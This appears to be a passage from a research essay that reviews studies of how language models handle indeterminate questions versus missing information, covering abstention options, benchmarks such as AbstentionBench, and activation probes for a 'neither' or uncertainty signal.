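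If an irrelevant remark moves a model's 50% split to 65%, the split is a poor guide to how evenly the arguments balance. But the model may still have had a view of the case. If it treated the case as borderline and still had to choose, nothing in the case itself would favour either action, and something irrelevant could easily tip the choice. A model that was ignorant and guessing would show the same instability.

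Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied models that make inconsistent choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several rankings often explained this pattern better than the usual explanation, that a model has one ranking and applies it with some random error. One of the tasks used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Models with different overall rankings could still share some component rankings.

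An evenly split verdict may therefore combine two definite ones. These could resemble the views of a person torn between two moral theories, one of which may be correct, or they could equally reflect two ways of making "better" precise, neither more correct than the other. The pattern of choices is the same in both cases, so further questions would be needed to find out which description fits.

### When the facts are complete

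Some studies outside morality distinguish more strictly between questions that have no definite answer and questions that can't be answered because information is missing. In *Neither True nor False*, the prompt states every relevant fact, such as that three of the five hearts on a card are red. Since this leaves nothing to find out, the correct answer to both "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" is "neither", not "unknown".

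It tested seven small open models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 100 scenarios with ten versions each. Without examples or further guidance, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5% of scenarios on average. The best, gemma-2, did so in 15%. The models got the facts right, almost always judging "All the hearts were red" false and "Not all the hearts were red" true. They answered "neither" more often for the positive sentence (40% of the time) than for the negative one (8%), which they called false in 84% of cases.

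Explaining the rule to the models had very uneven effects. Yi-1.5 went from identifying the gap in 1% of scenarios to 56%. Llama-3.1 went from 2% to none, and the share of scenarios in which it labelled both sentences false rose from 54% to 99%.

This is direct evidence that some small, older models turn "neither true nor false" into "false". We can only guess whether larger and newer models do the same with "permissible". The gap in the hearts example comes from how plural sentences work, not from a scale of seconds or competing values, so a model could learn to handle one kind of gap without the other.

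*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions about what someone prefers. It uses "indeterminacy" for two kinds of question. In some, the stated preferences leave the answer open. In others, the information is complete but the model has to find an arrangement that does not exist, such as a way to pair people that meets a very strict test of stability.

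The models had great difficulty with missing information. Suppose someone ranks four items *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in that order. The ranking does not settle whether they would rather have *a* and *d* together or *b* and *c* together. On almost every question like this, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom said they were making an assumption. When the authors later gave credit to answers that stated the assumption, the result hardly changed.

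Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped in some tasks. On questions about partly ordered preferences, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at noticing when the preferences left the answer open, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question. Similarly, when the models were allowed to return nothing in the task with impossible arrangements, they recognised more of the impossible cases but also rejected more of the possible ones.

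Writing and running code greatly improved the models' performance on arrangements, because a program can search and report that it found nothing. It did not help at all on the bundles, because the models wrote the unsupported assumption into the program. Changing the prompt helped more on questions with missing information than on impossible arrangements. The authors conclude that a single general fault in calibration does not explain both failures.

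This result comes closer than the other behavioural results to showing that models handle "I lack information" and "there is nothing to find" differently. But "No such arrangement exists" is a provable mathematical truth, so the question of whether one exists has a determinate answer. The result therefore gives only indirect support to the idea that models might separate moral ignorance from moral indeterminacy.

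### What an "unknown" option measures

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that adding "Unknown" to the list of answers, a natural remedy for forced verdicts, can itself cause models to abstain. They gave three small commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every question had a definite answer, but when "Unknown" was available, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers.

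Ling and colleagues then changed the wording of the third answer. "I don't know" describes the speaker and "Indeterminate" describes the question, so a model that distinguished ignorance from indeterminacy should use them differently. The models chose each about as often as "Unknown". Even when the third answer was a meaningless word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate at which models chose it stayed within 6.2 points of the original. One model's explanation described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

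In another test, the models had to indicate whether they had abstained because they were unable to answer or because the question was objectively unanswerable. They gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every one of those questions had an answer. The models were therefore describing their own difficulty as a fact about the question, which is the mistake Dworkin warns against when people move from "I am uncertain" to "There is no right answer".

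When the models had to choose between true and false, they got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions, but this seems too strong. Guessing would give 50%, so the models would score 66% if they could work out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest (0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.66). Much of the abstention may therefore have been reasonable, although the explanation for it was wrong.

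Still, the models chose "Unknown" far more often when the premises left the conclusion open. In the Gemma 4 family, the larger instruction-tuned models also abstained less on questions with a definite answer, so the effect may be weaker in the most capable models. None of the questions was moral, and nobody has shown that a model asked about Darryl's 35 seconds would treat "indeterminate" and "I don't know" as interchangeable. But the result does mean that a researcher cannot take either answer at face value.

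Ling and colleagues suggest that models fail to tell the two apart because of how developers train them. One training example may teach a model to abstain because a question has no answer, and another because the question is too hard for it. The model gives the same response and earns the same reward in both cases, so training gives it no incentive to distinguish them.

Common scoring methods have the same weakness. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether another model abstained properly. For subjective questions, the judge accepts either the reply that there is no single objective answer or the reply that the answer is not known, so a model could get full marks while confusing the two every time.

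*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including MoralChoice, and tests 20 models, mostly from 2024. Its question categories include "answer unknown" and "subjective". The first covers questions that have no documented, agreed answer and that more details would not settle. This could include both questions nobody has solved and questions that have no answer. The second covers questions whose right answer depends on a person's viewpoint or experience, which is different from being indeterminate.

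The models abstained well on "answer unknown" questions but had much more trouble with subjective ones, so they did not treat all unanswerable questions alike. But the benchmark cannot show whether they gave the right reason for abstaining, because it counts any abstention as a success, whether the model says that it doesn't know or that the question has no settled answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, which fits the tendency of most reasoning models in *CLASH* to settle on a verdict.

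### Inside the models

A model might represent a distinction that its answers do not show. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something like this for reasoning models. Their internal states contained information about whether a problem was solvable, but their answers often did not include it.

Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Many probes sort statements only into true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third class, "neither". Its probe combines three classifiers, each trained to pick out one of the classes. It uses every word of a statement, whereas most earlier probes used only the last.

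Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the third group as true or false. The new probe separated all three groups much better, and it still worked fairly well on a subject it had not been trained on. They conclude that the models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false.

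This is a finding about ignorance because they define a statement as "neither" when the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. To ensure this, they invented the names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model cannot have learned anything about Staakess, but it has learned a great deal about cases like Darryl's and may have good support for saying that 35 seconds is borderline.

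The study is an imperfect test even of ignorance, because Staakess does not exist and so there is no fact about its location to know. The probe may also be responding to unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented statements are stand-ins, and that researchers still need to check whether models represent them the same way as facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context.

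Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tried to separate four kinds of uncertainty in three open reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. The four categories were "ambiguity", which includes vagueness and imprecision; "incompleteness", which means missing information or knowledge; "conflicting evidence"; and "general uncertainty". As defined, the first two come close to the distinction between a borderline case and ignorance.

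For each category, they collected words expressing that kind of doubt and words expressing the corresponding certainty. They found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each word, averaged the directions in each group, and subtracted the certainty average from the doubt average. They could then measure how strongly the model's activations at any point in its reasoning lined up with each category's direction.

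Two results suggest that the categories correspond to something in the models. In a preliminary check, Braun and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that produced one kind of doubt without naming it. The difference in activations for ambiguity pointed towards words like "ambiguous", and the difference for incompleteness pointed towards "cannot" and "unable". They also pushed the activations in one direction at a time while the model was writing. Pushing towards ambiguity made the model less confident in its text, so that direction affects its behaviour.

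Braun and colleagues adjusted the final four directions to be at right angles, so the angles are not evidence that the models keep the four kinds of doubt cleanly separate. Their main test combined the four with another measure of uncertainty and checked whether the total predicted errors, but not whether the method picked the right category. A wrong answer received a higher score than a right one about 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the best existing method. All the questions in that test had correct answers, and none came from a moral benchmark.

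One of their examples does involve a question that may have no answer. They asked Qwen3.5 whether Hamlet was left-handed, and it replied that Shakespeare never specifies this. At the word "specifies", the method registered mostly incompleteness, the category for missing information. But no research could reveal which hand Hamlet used, because there is nothing to know about him beyond what the play establishes. Many people would say the question has no answer, and none of the four categories is reserved for such questions.
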